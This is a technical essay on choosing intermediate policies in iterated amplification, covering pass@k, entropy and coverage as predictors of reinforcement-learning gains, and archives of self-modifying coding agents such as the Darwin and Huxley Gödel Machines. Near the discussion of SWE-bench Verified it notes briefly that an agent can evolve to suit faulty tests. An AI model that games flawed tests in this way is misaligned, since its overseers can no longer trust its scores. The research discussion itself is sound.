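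A higher score before reinforcement learning did not always lead to a higher score after it. Mistral's direct score kept rising through four passes over the same solutions, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the same source made it much better at first but worse after reinforcement learning. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved quickly, probably because those solutions were close to what they already wrote, but finished well behind models trained on a random selection. In one comparison on MATH500, a Llama model trained on more varied solutions started about 5% behind one trained repeatedly on fewer solutions, but finished about 6% ahead.

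Other researchers have found similar reversals. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), a model for detecting software vulnerabilities scored 9.1% lower after reinforcement learning if it had gone through the worked solutions five times instead of three. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model collapsed during reinforcement learning when it started from a version trained for 16 passes through the data. The researchers instead chose the version with eight passes, although its pass@1 was lower. The model also collapsed when it started from a version with only one pass.

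More fine-tuning can also be the better choice. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) compares reinforcement learning runs that started after one, two and three passes of fine-tuning on solutions from much stronger models. After 30 steps, the runs scored 43.0%, 47.1% and 48.7% on problems from an international competition, so an overseer who chose a less trained candidate would have ended up with a lower score.

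### Pass@k and held-out loss

Pass@64 requires at least 64 answers per question instead of one, and Kang and colleagues drew 256. This still takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning, where a single run took them up to five days on eight processors. If the amplification procedure draws 64 samples and uses a perfect checker, pass@64 is the amplified score. For other procedures, it only helps predict that score.

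A low pass@k can be hard to interpret. If 256 samples contain no right answer, the chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 1.2% (95% confidence). The model may also be able to do every part of a problem but not combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with three small language models on artificial tasks. Some models performed every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest amount of training on combined steps solved the problem.

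This weakness matters for iterated amplification, where the overseer can combine the steps herself. In Christiano's salt and sugar example, policy A never answers the full question, so its pass@k is zero for every k, but a person can still find the answer with A's help.

Held-out loss measures how poorly a candidate predicts worked solutions that it hasn't trained on. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the candidate gives each token (a word or part of a word) in a solution. The candidate doesn't have to write anything, so this needs less computation than pass@k. The loss tends to rise when a model memorises its training examples. But it isn't a fair way to compare candidates that trained on different kinds of solution, since each will find its own kind easier to predict. This is why half of the row in the table is empty.

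The loss on the training examples seems less informative. In an experiment in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), this loss fell from 0.44 to 0.16 between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, and the model's results after reinforcement learning improved sharply. By 4,000 steps the loss was 0.0004, so the model had nearly memorised the examples, but its results after reinforcement learning were neither much better nor any worse.

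### Entropy

Entropy measures how unsure a model is about its next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice with probabilities of 97% and 3% has an entropy of 0.13. Measuring entropy at the start of an answer takes even less compute than measuring direct performance, because the model doesn't have to write the answer.

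Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned two coding models for different lengths of time and then gave every version the same reinforcement learning. The pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B rose from 15.1% after one epoch on the worked solutions to 18.7% after 5.8 epochs, while its entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120. During reinforcement learning, the one-epoch version reached a pass@10 of 80.6%, compared with only 48.1% for the 5.8-epoch version. Across five versions and three repetitions, the best pass@10 had a rank correlation of −0.75 with the earlier pass@1 and +0.69 with the earlier entropy. Pass@64 would have been little help in choosing between the versions, because it was between 89.7% and 93.2% for all of them.

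These scores were the highest during training and came from small tests. A larger test after training showed a much smaller gap, with a pass@10 of 59.7% after one pass and 55.3% after 5.8 passes. By that measure, reinforcement learning had made every version of this model worse.

Aphale and Liu trace the reversal to GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem when all g sampled answers are right or all are wrong. If each answer is right with probability p, this happens with probability

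(1 − p)ᵍ + pᵍ.

With eight answers, more than half of the attempts at a problem are wasted if p is below 8.3%, and 85% are wasted if p is 2%. The version with 5.8 passes fell to 2% in one run. The other model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started at 35% or more in every version, and its versions kept their pass@10 order after reinforcement learning. Entropy may therefore matter mainly for models that start near the point where training loses its signal.

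Even for the Qwen model, entropy was a poor pass-or-fail test. Aphale and Liu's proposed cutoff flagged the version with 1.9 passes as risky, though that version did best in the larger test, and cleared the version with 3.8 passes, which did second worst. High entropy can also come from useless randomness. When Aphale and Liu used *label smoothing*, which trains a model to give a little probability to every token, pass@1 rose to 60.0% before reinforcement learning, but pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% during it.

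A formula from earlier research, which *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) restates, links entropy H and performance R during reinforcement learning:

R = −a·eᴴ + b.

The constants a and b must be fitted to the data. If the formula held exactly, a model with entropy H could gain at most a(eᴴ − 1) before its entropy reached zero. But two models with the same constants would both finish at b − a, so the one with lower entropy would gain less but reach the same result, which is what an overseer cares about.

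### Coverage

Pass@k works as a predictor partly because it shows whether a candidate gives good answers a usable amount of probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, developed a theory of this property, which they call *coverage*. Let π be a source of good answers and π̂ the model we want to judge. For a number N, they define

Cov_N = P[π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N],

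where x is a random question and y is a random answer to it from π. This is the proportion of the source's answers that the model is at least N times less likely to give, so a lower value is better.

For example, suppose the source solves a problem by three methods, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The model uses them with probabilities of 30%, 1% and 0.001%, and otherwise fails. The ratios of the source's probabilities to the model's are 2, 30 and 10,000. With N = 16, the model misses the second and third methods, so Cov_N is 0.4. With N = 64, it misses only the third, and Cov_N is 0.1.

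Chen and colleagues prove that *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, works well if and only if coverage is good. With a number of samples proportional to N, its performance falls short of the source's by Cov_N, up to constant factors.

Cross-entropy, the usual measure of a language model's training, is less informative here. Apart from a term that is the same for every model, it is the average logarithm of π/π̂. In the example, this average is 2.4. If the probability of the third method fell from 0.001% to 10⁻⁵⁰, the average would rise to 12.7, even though 64 samples would almost certainly miss that method in both cases. A low average does guarantee some coverage, since Cov_N is at most the average divided by ln(N/e). But for the original figures and N = 64, this upper bound is 0.75, while the true value is 0.1.

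Their main theorem shows that ordinary next-token training can achieve good coverage even when cross-entropy is very poor. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of a rare kind and the model trains on 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of the examples is of that kind, in which case the model may give it a probability of zero. The cross-entropy would then be infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of the answers. The theorem's bound on Cov_N falls as the number of examples grows and doesn't depend directly on the length of the answers, while the gap in cross-entropy can grow in proportion to length. The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the source exactly, which may not hold for a real network.

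In an experiment on finding routes through graphs, cross-entropy improved steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the best cross-entropy could have poor coverage. Chen and colleagues propose choosing by tournament instead. Each pair of candidates is compared by how often one gives a good answer at least N times as much probability as the other does. The winner is the candidate whose worst result against any rival is the least bad. They prove that the winner's coverage is nearly as good as the best candidate's, although the winner may need more samples to achieve it.

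An overseer could run this tournament on the answers she has already collected from A⁺, without drawing any new samples. She would learn which candidate could best recover those answers with repeated sampling and a good checker, but not which would do best in a vote or as an assistant, or which would go furthest beyond A⁺. Chen and colleagues also note that the minimum conditions for successful reinforcement learning remain unclear, and that their definition doesn't count cases where a model reaches the right answer by reasoning that the source never uses.

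### A trial amplification

The overseer can also amplify each candidate on a sample of questions and score the answers. This measures how well each candidate would perform when amplified in the next round, without distilling anything. But she has to run the full amplification for every question, and telling similar candidates apart can take thousands of questions. AlphaGo Zero's matches between networks were trials of this kind, with the winner determined by the rules of Go. In a task without such rules, the overseer would have to judge the amplified answers herself.

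Shortening the trial saves computation but may change what it measures. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can prepare a language model for reinforcement learning. The agents have 12 hours, and each model they submit then gets five hours of reinforcement learning. That was enough for only 88 to 273 updates, which mostly taught the models to format their answers, so the final score largely reflected how good the submitted model already was. Models that wrote long answers also got fewer updates in the time allowed. One model scored 28.6% on competition mathematics problems after only 97 updates, while two that wrote short answers scored 9% to 11% after 200 to 250.

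*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) avoided this problem by continuing every run until its results stopped improving, but that removes most of the saving in computation. Stopping early is risky because the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest, as Kang and colleagues point out. As a compromise, Aphale and Liu measured how quickly entropy fell during the first 150 of 400 steps. Stopping a bad run at that point saves 62.5% of its computation. Their test identified the version that finished worst but missed the second worst.

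Results from earlier runs can help too. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined which problems improve when different teams apply reinforcement learning to the same base model. For two base models, the gains in one existing trained version correlated at 0.52 and 0.34 with those in a new run. A larger model's success rate on each problem was a worse predictor, at 0.38 and 0.22, and so was the best measurement from the base model alone. An overseer who has amplified a candidate before can therefore learn something about where it will gain next time, although these results don't show which of two candidates to choose.

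### Training for amplified performance

Selection can only find the best of the candidates she already has. If she can calculate how a policy's parameters affect its amplified score, she can train the policy to raise that score directly.

A policy that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Write u = 1 − p, so that the score is 1 − uᵏ. Its derivative with respect to u is −kuᵏ⁻¹, and the gradient of u is −∇p. The two minus signs cancel, which gives

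∇[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p.

Ordinary training follows ∇p, where p is the probability that the policy solves a given problem. Training for pass@k follows the same gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. With k = 8, this factor is 8 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 3.8 for a hard problem with p = 0.1, and 8 × 0.1⁷ = 0.0000008 for an easy one with p = 0.9. Pass@8 training gives almost four times the ordinary weight to the hard problem and almost none to the easy one. The factor is above 1 only for problems that the policy solves less than about 26% of the time.

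But this doesn't help much with problems that the policy almost never solves, because the factor can't exceed 8 and ∇p may be tiny. If one parameter controls p through the standard logistic curve, then ∇p = p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Multiplying ∇p by the factor gives 8p(1 − p)⁸, which is highest at p = 1/9. If p is zero, there are no successes to learn from, whatever k is.

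*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces a way to estimate this gradient from a batch of scored answers, for any k up to the batch size. Training with a higher k solved more problems and harder ones, and gradually reducing k during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k. The method also made progress on difficult problems where ordinary training stalled. *POPE* (2026) suggests that training may stall because improving on problems the model can already solve interferes with learning to solve new ones.

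Improving amplified performance may lower direct performance. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with an easy problem, which the policy solves 86% of the time, and a hard one, which it solves 10% of the time. Almost any parameter change that helps with one hurts the other. With k = 10, the hard problem's factor is 3.9 and the easy problem's is 0.0000002, so a training step improves performance on the hard problem and worsens it on the easy one. Average pass@10 rises, but average pass@1 falls. An overseer who needs both can train on a weighted sum of direct and amplified performance.

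Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained models for use with a verifier that selects the best of several answers. The models learned to mix their best answers with more varied ones, and best-of-N performance improved. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes another method from 2024, which trains a model to reproduce the answers that best-of-N would select. This is ordinary distillation, which makes the new policy B behave like A⁺, whereas Chow and colleagues' method makes B more useful inside the next amplification, B⁺.

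The same idea applies to preparing a model for reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PEAR, a method that adjusts how much each part of a worked solution counts in fine-tuning, because the model will later learn from its own answers rather than someone else's. PEAR raised pass@8 after reinforcement learning by up to 30 percentage points on AIME 2025, although that competition has only 30 problems.

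All these methods score very large numbers of answers during training, which is practical when a program does the scoring but not when each score takes a day of a person's work. In that case, the overseer would first have to train a model to imitate her part, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2018, and would then be optimising for scores based on the imitation.

### Choosing a starting point for what it becomes

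*Model-agnostic meta-learning*, a method from 2017, also judges a model by its later performance. It looks for parameters from which a little training gives good results on each of several tasks. If Lᵢ is the error on task i and each task gets one training step of size α, the method chooses the starting point θ that minimises

Σ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)).

For example, let θ be a single number, with errors of θ² on one task and 0.1(θ − 1)² on another. The total error before training is smallest at θ = 0.09, where it is 0.09. With α = 0.5, one training step solves the first task from any starting point but moves θ only a tenth of the way to the second task's optimum, θ = 1. The best starting point for one step of training is therefore θ = 1. The total error there is 1 before training, about 11 times the minimum, but zero on both tasks after training. Training from θ = 0.09 leaves an error of 0.07.

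The worse start therefore ends up ahead, but choosing it isn't necessary, since it was already perfect on the second task and the other start would nearly catch up with enough further steps.

The method can also be short-sighted. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) studies how to choose the size of each training step. When training is noisy and some parameters affect the error much more strongly than others, choosing each step size to minimise the error one step later gives poor long-run results. Small steps reduce the noise immediately but leave the parameters with weak effects almost untrained. If there is no noise, or if all the parameters affect the error equally strongly, looking one step ahead gives the best possible schedule.

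Looking further ahead helps more on some problems than on others. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) found that judging training settings by the result of a whole short run, instead of a few steps, gave much better results on several small datasets. It made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the paper suggests the search may have been getting stuck in local optima.

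### Looking several rounds ahead

A trial amplification has the same limitation, because it measures only the next round. Suppose candidate X scores 80% when amplified and Y scores 75%. X can then train only policies that score 80% when amplified, while Y can train one that scores 90%. The overseer would choose X after a one-round trial, but Y after a two-round trial. She wanted to avoid judging policies by their present performance, but judging them by their performance one round later can lead to the same mistake. A longer trial doesn't remove the problem, because a candidate can lead for any fixed number of rounds and then stop improving.

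The number of amplifications also grows quickly with the length of the trial. If each policy can train ten others, examining every chain of three rounds takes 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 amplifications, and all but the last round require distillation too. Trying each of the ten initial candidates and then following the greedy rule for the remaining two rounds takes only 30. If one of the ten is the greedy rule's own first choice, the best chain found this way does at least as well over those three rounds as following the greedy rule throughout. But this plan would miss a chain that needs two unusual choices.

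If she plans to stop after a fixed number of rounds, such as three, she never has to look further ahead than that. If amplification is order-preserving and there is always a greatest candidate, she doesn't have to look ahead at all.

She can also search a fixed number of rounds ahead if a measurable gain is always that close. Suppose that from every policy short of the target, some chain of at most two rounds raises the measured score by at least 5 points out of 100. She can then examine all chains of up to two rounds, follow one that gives such a gain, and repeat. Since the score can't rise by 5 points more than 20 times, she reaches the target within 40 rounds. This plan allows the intermediate policy in a chain to score lower than the one before it.

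Shrinking gains can also justify stopping a trial. Suppose that no candidate gained more than 2 points in the trial's last round, and that each later gain will be at most half the one before. Each candidate's later gains then add up to at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points. If scores never fall, the candidate that leads at the end of the trial will finish within 2 points of the best. But it is hard to know that gains will keep shrinking. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, the model's direct scores barely indicated how much more it would gain from reinforcement learning after another 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

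## When does it pay to keep several policies instead of one?

An overseer who can't tell which candidate policy will lead to the most improvement can store several in an *archive* and return to an earlier one if the latest stops improving.

### Why an unused policy does no harm

Replacing a policy can lose abilities the old one had. In the reinforcement learning experiments, some models learned to solve new problems but stopped solving old ones. Adding the new policy to an archive instead avoids this loss. Let S be the set of policies the overseer has kept, and S⁺ the best she can do with help from any of them. She can ignore any policy she adds to S, so S⁺ never gets worse as S grows, even if the new policy would amplify badly on its own.

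With unlimited storage, she would never have to choose an intermediate policy. Suppose that in every round she trains and keeps every policy in 𝒜 that S⁺ is at least as good as. Take any chain B₀, B₁, B₂, … that starts from a policy she has. If her set contains Bₙ, then S⁺ is at least as good as Bₙ⁺, because she could consult Bₙ alone. By the definition of a chain, Bₙ⁺ is at least as good as Bₙ₊₁, so she adds Bₙ₊₁ in the next round. After n rounds, her set contains every policy that a chain of n steps can reach.

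An archive of every candidate policy may be exponentially large, so keeping them all replaces the search problem with a storage problem. If the overseer can keep only some of the candidates, she has to choose among them again, and the archive is no longer guaranteed to contain the one she needs. A small archive can still help. In the four-policy example, where only B can train the target, an overseer who trained A first could return to the starting policy and train B if she had kept the starting policy.

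Storage is usually the least demanding part of keeping several policies. An eight-billion-parameter network takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand fit into 16 terabytes. Testing takes more resources, because each policy has to be scored to find out what it is good for.

Consulting more policies also uses her time and samples. In the example with P, Q, ten problems and a perfect checker, suppose she can draw ten answers per problem. With Q alone, she solves 97.2% of the problems on average. If she takes one answer from P and nine from Q, she solves 98.4%, because P needs only one answer to solve each of its six problems. If she takes five from each, she solves only 93.3%, which is less than with Q alone.

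### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests and an archive.

Their system improves *coding agents*, programs that let a language model run commands and edit files. The language model stays fixed, and each agent rewrites the program around it. The first agent had two tools: a command line and an editor that could only view or replace whole files.

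In each iteration, the system draws a parent agent from the archive. A separate language model usually reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement, which the parent then makes to a copy of its own code. The system tests each new agent on ten tasks and tests the more promising agents further. Any agent that can still edit code enters the archive, however low its score.

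The chance of drawing an agent as a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is its score and n is the number of working children it already has. For example, an agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent. Every agent keeps some chance unless its score is perfect.

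Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The table shows the best scores on subsets of each benchmark:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
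| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the successful line on SWE-bench, the agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but their descendants later beat every earlier agent. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Part of each drop may be noise, though, since an agent doesn't get exactly the same score every time it is tested.

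The version in the last row removed selection as well as the archive, because it replaced its agent with any child that worked, even a much worse one. The version that always modified the best agent is a fairer comparison, and it finished about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so ordinary variation in the full system is unlikely to explain the gap. However, one run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the versions in the last two rows.

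### How much selection alone explains

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) re-examines the public logs of these runs. If an agent learns from the failure it has just seen, its child should fix that failure more often than the parent's other failures. Of 145 changes, 12 fixed the failure that prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. A typical change in the full system's SWE-bench run fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six.

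He then simulated the SWE-bench runs with changes that had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones. With the full system's rules for choosing parents, the best simulated agent typically reached 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Without an archive or selection, it typically reached 24%, compared with 23%. Because he took the settings from the same runs, the simulation checks that selection could be enough to produce these scores but doesn't prove that nothing else contributed.

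Better agents didn't make better changes to themselves either, according to He, which matters for how we interpret weaker intermediates. A low-scoring ancestor can appear in a successful line because it had unusual potential, or because the system tried many random changes and some of them came before a lucky one. The archive would be useful in both cases, but only in the first would the ancestor resemble a policy that amplifies unusually well.

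Keeping several policies isn't always worthwhile. In a separate experiment by He, small language models revised their own instructions. A simple loop of eight revisions ended with about the same average accuracy on new questions as GEPA, a method that keeps a pool of candidate instructions.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine still favours parents with high scores. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026; first released October 2025) argue that this is often a mistake, because a high-scoring agent may have poor descendants while a lower-scoring one has better ones. They call this the *metaproductivity–performance mismatch*.

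Their alternative scores an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The ideal measure, *clade metaproductivity* or CMP, is the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where a′ ranges over the final clade of a, and U is an agent's true success rate. This is close to a graded version of reachability, since it values a policy by the best policy that the search is likely to reach from it.

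Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to carry out the Gödel machine's rule. The machine there chooses only between a parent and its latest child and never returns to another branch, so the value of continuing from an agent is the value of its clade. The theorem doesn't cover how well the rule works when CMP is an estimate.

They estimate it by pooling test results. If n_s and n_f are the total successes and failures of everyone in the clade, the estimate is

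n_s / (n_s + n_f).

An agent can have a lower score than another agent but a better clade. Suppose agent X has solved 8 tasks out of 20, and its two children have solved 3 out of 5 and 12 out of 20. The clade's total is 23 out of 45, or 51%. Agent Y has solved 9 out of 20, but its children have solved only 2 out of 10 and 4 out of 10, so its clade's total is 15 out of 40, or 38%.

This estimate is an average, but CMP depends on the best descendant. The algorithm reduces the difference by testing strong agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. If one descendant solves 30 of 50 tasks and four others each solve 1 of 5, the pooled rate is 49%, while the average of the five scores is 28%.

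The search begins with a single agent and repeats these steps until its budget runs out:

1. Decide whether to create an agent or test an existing one. If N is the number of tests so far, the system creates an agent whenever the archive holds no more than N^0.6 agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 56 after 800.
2. To create one, draw a random number for each agent from a beta distribution with parameters τ(1 + n_s) and τ(1 + n_f), using the totals for its clade. The agent with the highest number modifies itself, and the child joins the archive.
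3. To test one, draw numbers in the same way but use each agent's own successes and failures. The agent with the highest number attempts one new task. The system adds the result to that agent's record and to the clade totals of all its ancestors.

Drawing at random in this way is called *Thompson sampling*. It usually picks the agent with the best record but sometimes picks one whose quality is still uncertain. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so the draws become less random as the search goes on. In the example, X would beat Y in about 90% of draws at the start, and in over 99% once three quarters of the budget had been used.

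At the end, the system returns the agent whose beta distribution has the highest value at a chosen percentile. A low percentile favours agents that have been tested many times. This is a useful precaution, since Wang and colleagues noticed that agents with few results tended to look too good, because many tests ran at once and the easy tasks finished first.

Testing one task at a time also saves effort. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks, so an agent that fails nine in a row is still tested on a tenth. The newer system can stop after a few failures and use the remaining tests elsewhere.

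### How well the clade measure worked

Wang and colleagues compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, an earlier system that always modifies its best agent. After each run, they calculated how well the measure used by that run's system predicted the score of each agent's best-scoring descendant.

| System and measure | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
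|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

In the weighted figures, agents with more tests count for more. To avoid predicting a result from itself, Wang and colleagues removed the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant before calculating the clade measure.

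The clade measure did better in every column, though only slightly in the unweighted SWE-bench comparison. An agent's own score was also a useful guide, since all its correlations were positive. But the comparison isn't like for like, because each row comes from a different tree of agents, and an agent with only one child has no clade left to measure after the removals. A new agent has no descendants, so the system can judge it only by its own tests. The measure therefore can't replace trials of several rounds, because it relies on their results.

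The practical gains were smaller than the correlations suggest. With 800 tests for each system and the same starting agent, these were the results:

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
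| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On each benchmark, the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks, which could easily be luck. The time saving is much larger, a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot. Part of it comes from running tests and modifications at the same time, which doesn't depend on the clade measure.

A longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used, the final agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent. The final agent solved about eleven more tasks than the starting agent and one more than the human-designed agent.

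In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of coding ability, because leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faults matter less when comparing two systems that use the same model on the same tasks, but an agent can still evolve to suit faulty tests. Wang and colleagues also tested their final agent on the newer SWE-Bench-Live Lite, where it scored 27.0%, ahead of the previous best of 24.7%.

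### Successors in 2026

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran the Huxley-Gödel Machine with a different language model. Scores again improved, from 68.3% to 73.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and from 50.8% to 77.9% on Polyglot. However, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored slightly lower than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks (13.3% against 16.7%).

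Liu and colleagues' own system also uses the archive as evidence. When an agent fails a task, the system can show it how an agent from another branch handled the same task, or compare the agent's results on several tasks to find a shared weakness. With the same number of tests and modifications as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the system scored 78.3% on SWE-bench and 93.2% on Polyglot. Without the comparisons between branches, it scored 74.6% on Polyglot. They acknowledge that they ran few repetitions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

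An overseer could use an archive in the same way. If one policy answers a question well and another fails, comparing their work may show her what to teach the weaker one. She would get this benefit even if she always trained from the best policy.

Other successors change what evolves. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the procedure for improving agents editable too. Its comparison without an archive again replaces each agent with the next one, so it also doesn't isolate the value of keeping old agents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) keeps the clade sampling but lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes together with the Gödel machines, develops new tools while working on a task.

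### Older searches with archives and populations

The idea of keeping unpromising candidates is much older than these agents. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's *novelty search* rewards a candidate for behaving differently from those already in an archive, regardless of how close it is to the goal. This can help a robot in a maze where the direct route leads to a dead end, since the robot may have to move away from the exit to reach it. *Go-Explore*, a 2019 method for video games, stores the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. Zhang and colleagues based their rule for choosing parents on Go-Explore.

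Keeping a population doesn't by itself prevent short-sighted choices. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method that trains many networks at once. The weaker ones copy the weights of better ones and then try slightly different training settings. Dalibard and Jaderberg say in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) that this favours short-term gains and can lead to poor final results. For example, small training steps can help a network at first but hold it back later. If every network copies the first one to use small steps, the population loses the alternatives.

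Dalibard and Jaderberg's version trains some members of the population for long-term performance. It assumes that if two networks have similar scores and similar settings, the one improving faster will finish ahead. If one network scores 70% and gains 0.1 points an hour, and another scores 69% and gains 0.5, the second will take the lead after two and a half hours at those rates. The method beat ordinary population-based training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and matched a hand-tuned schedule. It also learned faster and reached higher scores on reinforcement learning tasks.

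This evidence is closer to iterated amplification than the evidence from coding agents, because it involves trained weights. But fast improvement may not last, so an overseer who compared a new policy with one that had been through many rounds might mistake easy early progress for greater potential.

### Bacteria that started behind

Biologists have seen the same reversal in bacteria. In 2011, Woods and colleagues studied four *E. coli* strains from an early stage of a long-running evolution experiment. The descendants of two strains later took over the population, and the other two lines died out. The eventual winners were less fit than the eventual losers at the early stage, but they tended to end up ahead when the researchers let the strains evolve again in many separate populations. The losers had an early mutation that apparently reduced the benefit of a later one.

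The rerun shows that the winners had greater potential and weren't just lucky. None of the Gödel machine comparisons repeated the search many times from both a strong agent and a weak one. The original population also worked as a temporary archive, since it kept the weaker strains alive long enough to catch up. A researcher who had saved only the fittest strain would have lost the eventual winners.

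Reversals like this seem to be exceptions. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* found that short-term fitness largely, but not entirely, predicts which strains do best in the long run. But *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* notes that even closely related microbes can adapt at reliably different rates. Useful mutations may arise more often in one microbe than in another, or help it more because of the genes it already has.

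Selection can also favour the ability to adapt. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment by Barnett and colleagues, who forced bacterial populations to switch repeatedly between two states. One line evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated very easily, which let the line switch quickly. As with the clade measure, a line succeeded because of what its descendants could do.

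### From editable code to trained policies

The language model in the Gödel machines never changes. The agents evolve better ways of using it, such as making several attempts at a task and picking the best. These methods are closer to new amplification procedures than to new policies, so their success doesn't show that an archive of trained policies would help as much.

Creating a new agent also requires only a code edit that leaves the rest of the program unchanged, while creating a new policy requires a round of distillation, which can change the policy's answers to many questions at once. If the new policy is trained from random weights, it inherits from earlier policies only what the training answers contain.

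The greatest difference is in testing, since a program rather than an overseer scored every attempt in these experiments. If each of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 800 tests had taken an overseer a day, the search would have required more than two years of her work. If she had changed her standards during the search, she would also have had to retest old policies before comparing them with new ones.

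### When an archive beats more training

Suppose an overseer has enough compute for ten more training runs. She could do them one after another, each from the latest policy, or start all ten from the same policy and keep the best result. If each run gains μ points on average, the first plan gains an average of 10μ. The second gains an average of μ plus the average margin by which the best of ten runs beats the average run.

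He's figures for the Darwin Gödel Machine give a rough estimate of that extra gain. Score changes from parent to child had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, and noise alone could produce one of 3.3. If the changes follow a normal distribution, picking the highest score out of ten adds about 9 points of real improvement. The second plan is therefore better if μ is below about 1 point, and the first is better above that. In the full system's SWE-bench run, the average change was 1.1 points, with a wide margin of error. Training the best policy further is the better choice when each round reliably improves it, as in AlphaGo Zero. When results vary widely around a small average gain, she should keep several candidates, as long as she has the resources to test them.

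She also needs an archive if a round can lead to a dead end. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of producing a policy that can't lead any further. Without an earlier policy to return to, she gets through ten rounds only 35% of the time. If she keeps the previous policies, notices each dead end after three rounds and tries again, she needs about 13 rounds on average to complete the ten. This assumes that each new attempt also has a 90% chance of success. If the greedy rule would always lead her into the same dead end, she has to try something different when she goes back.

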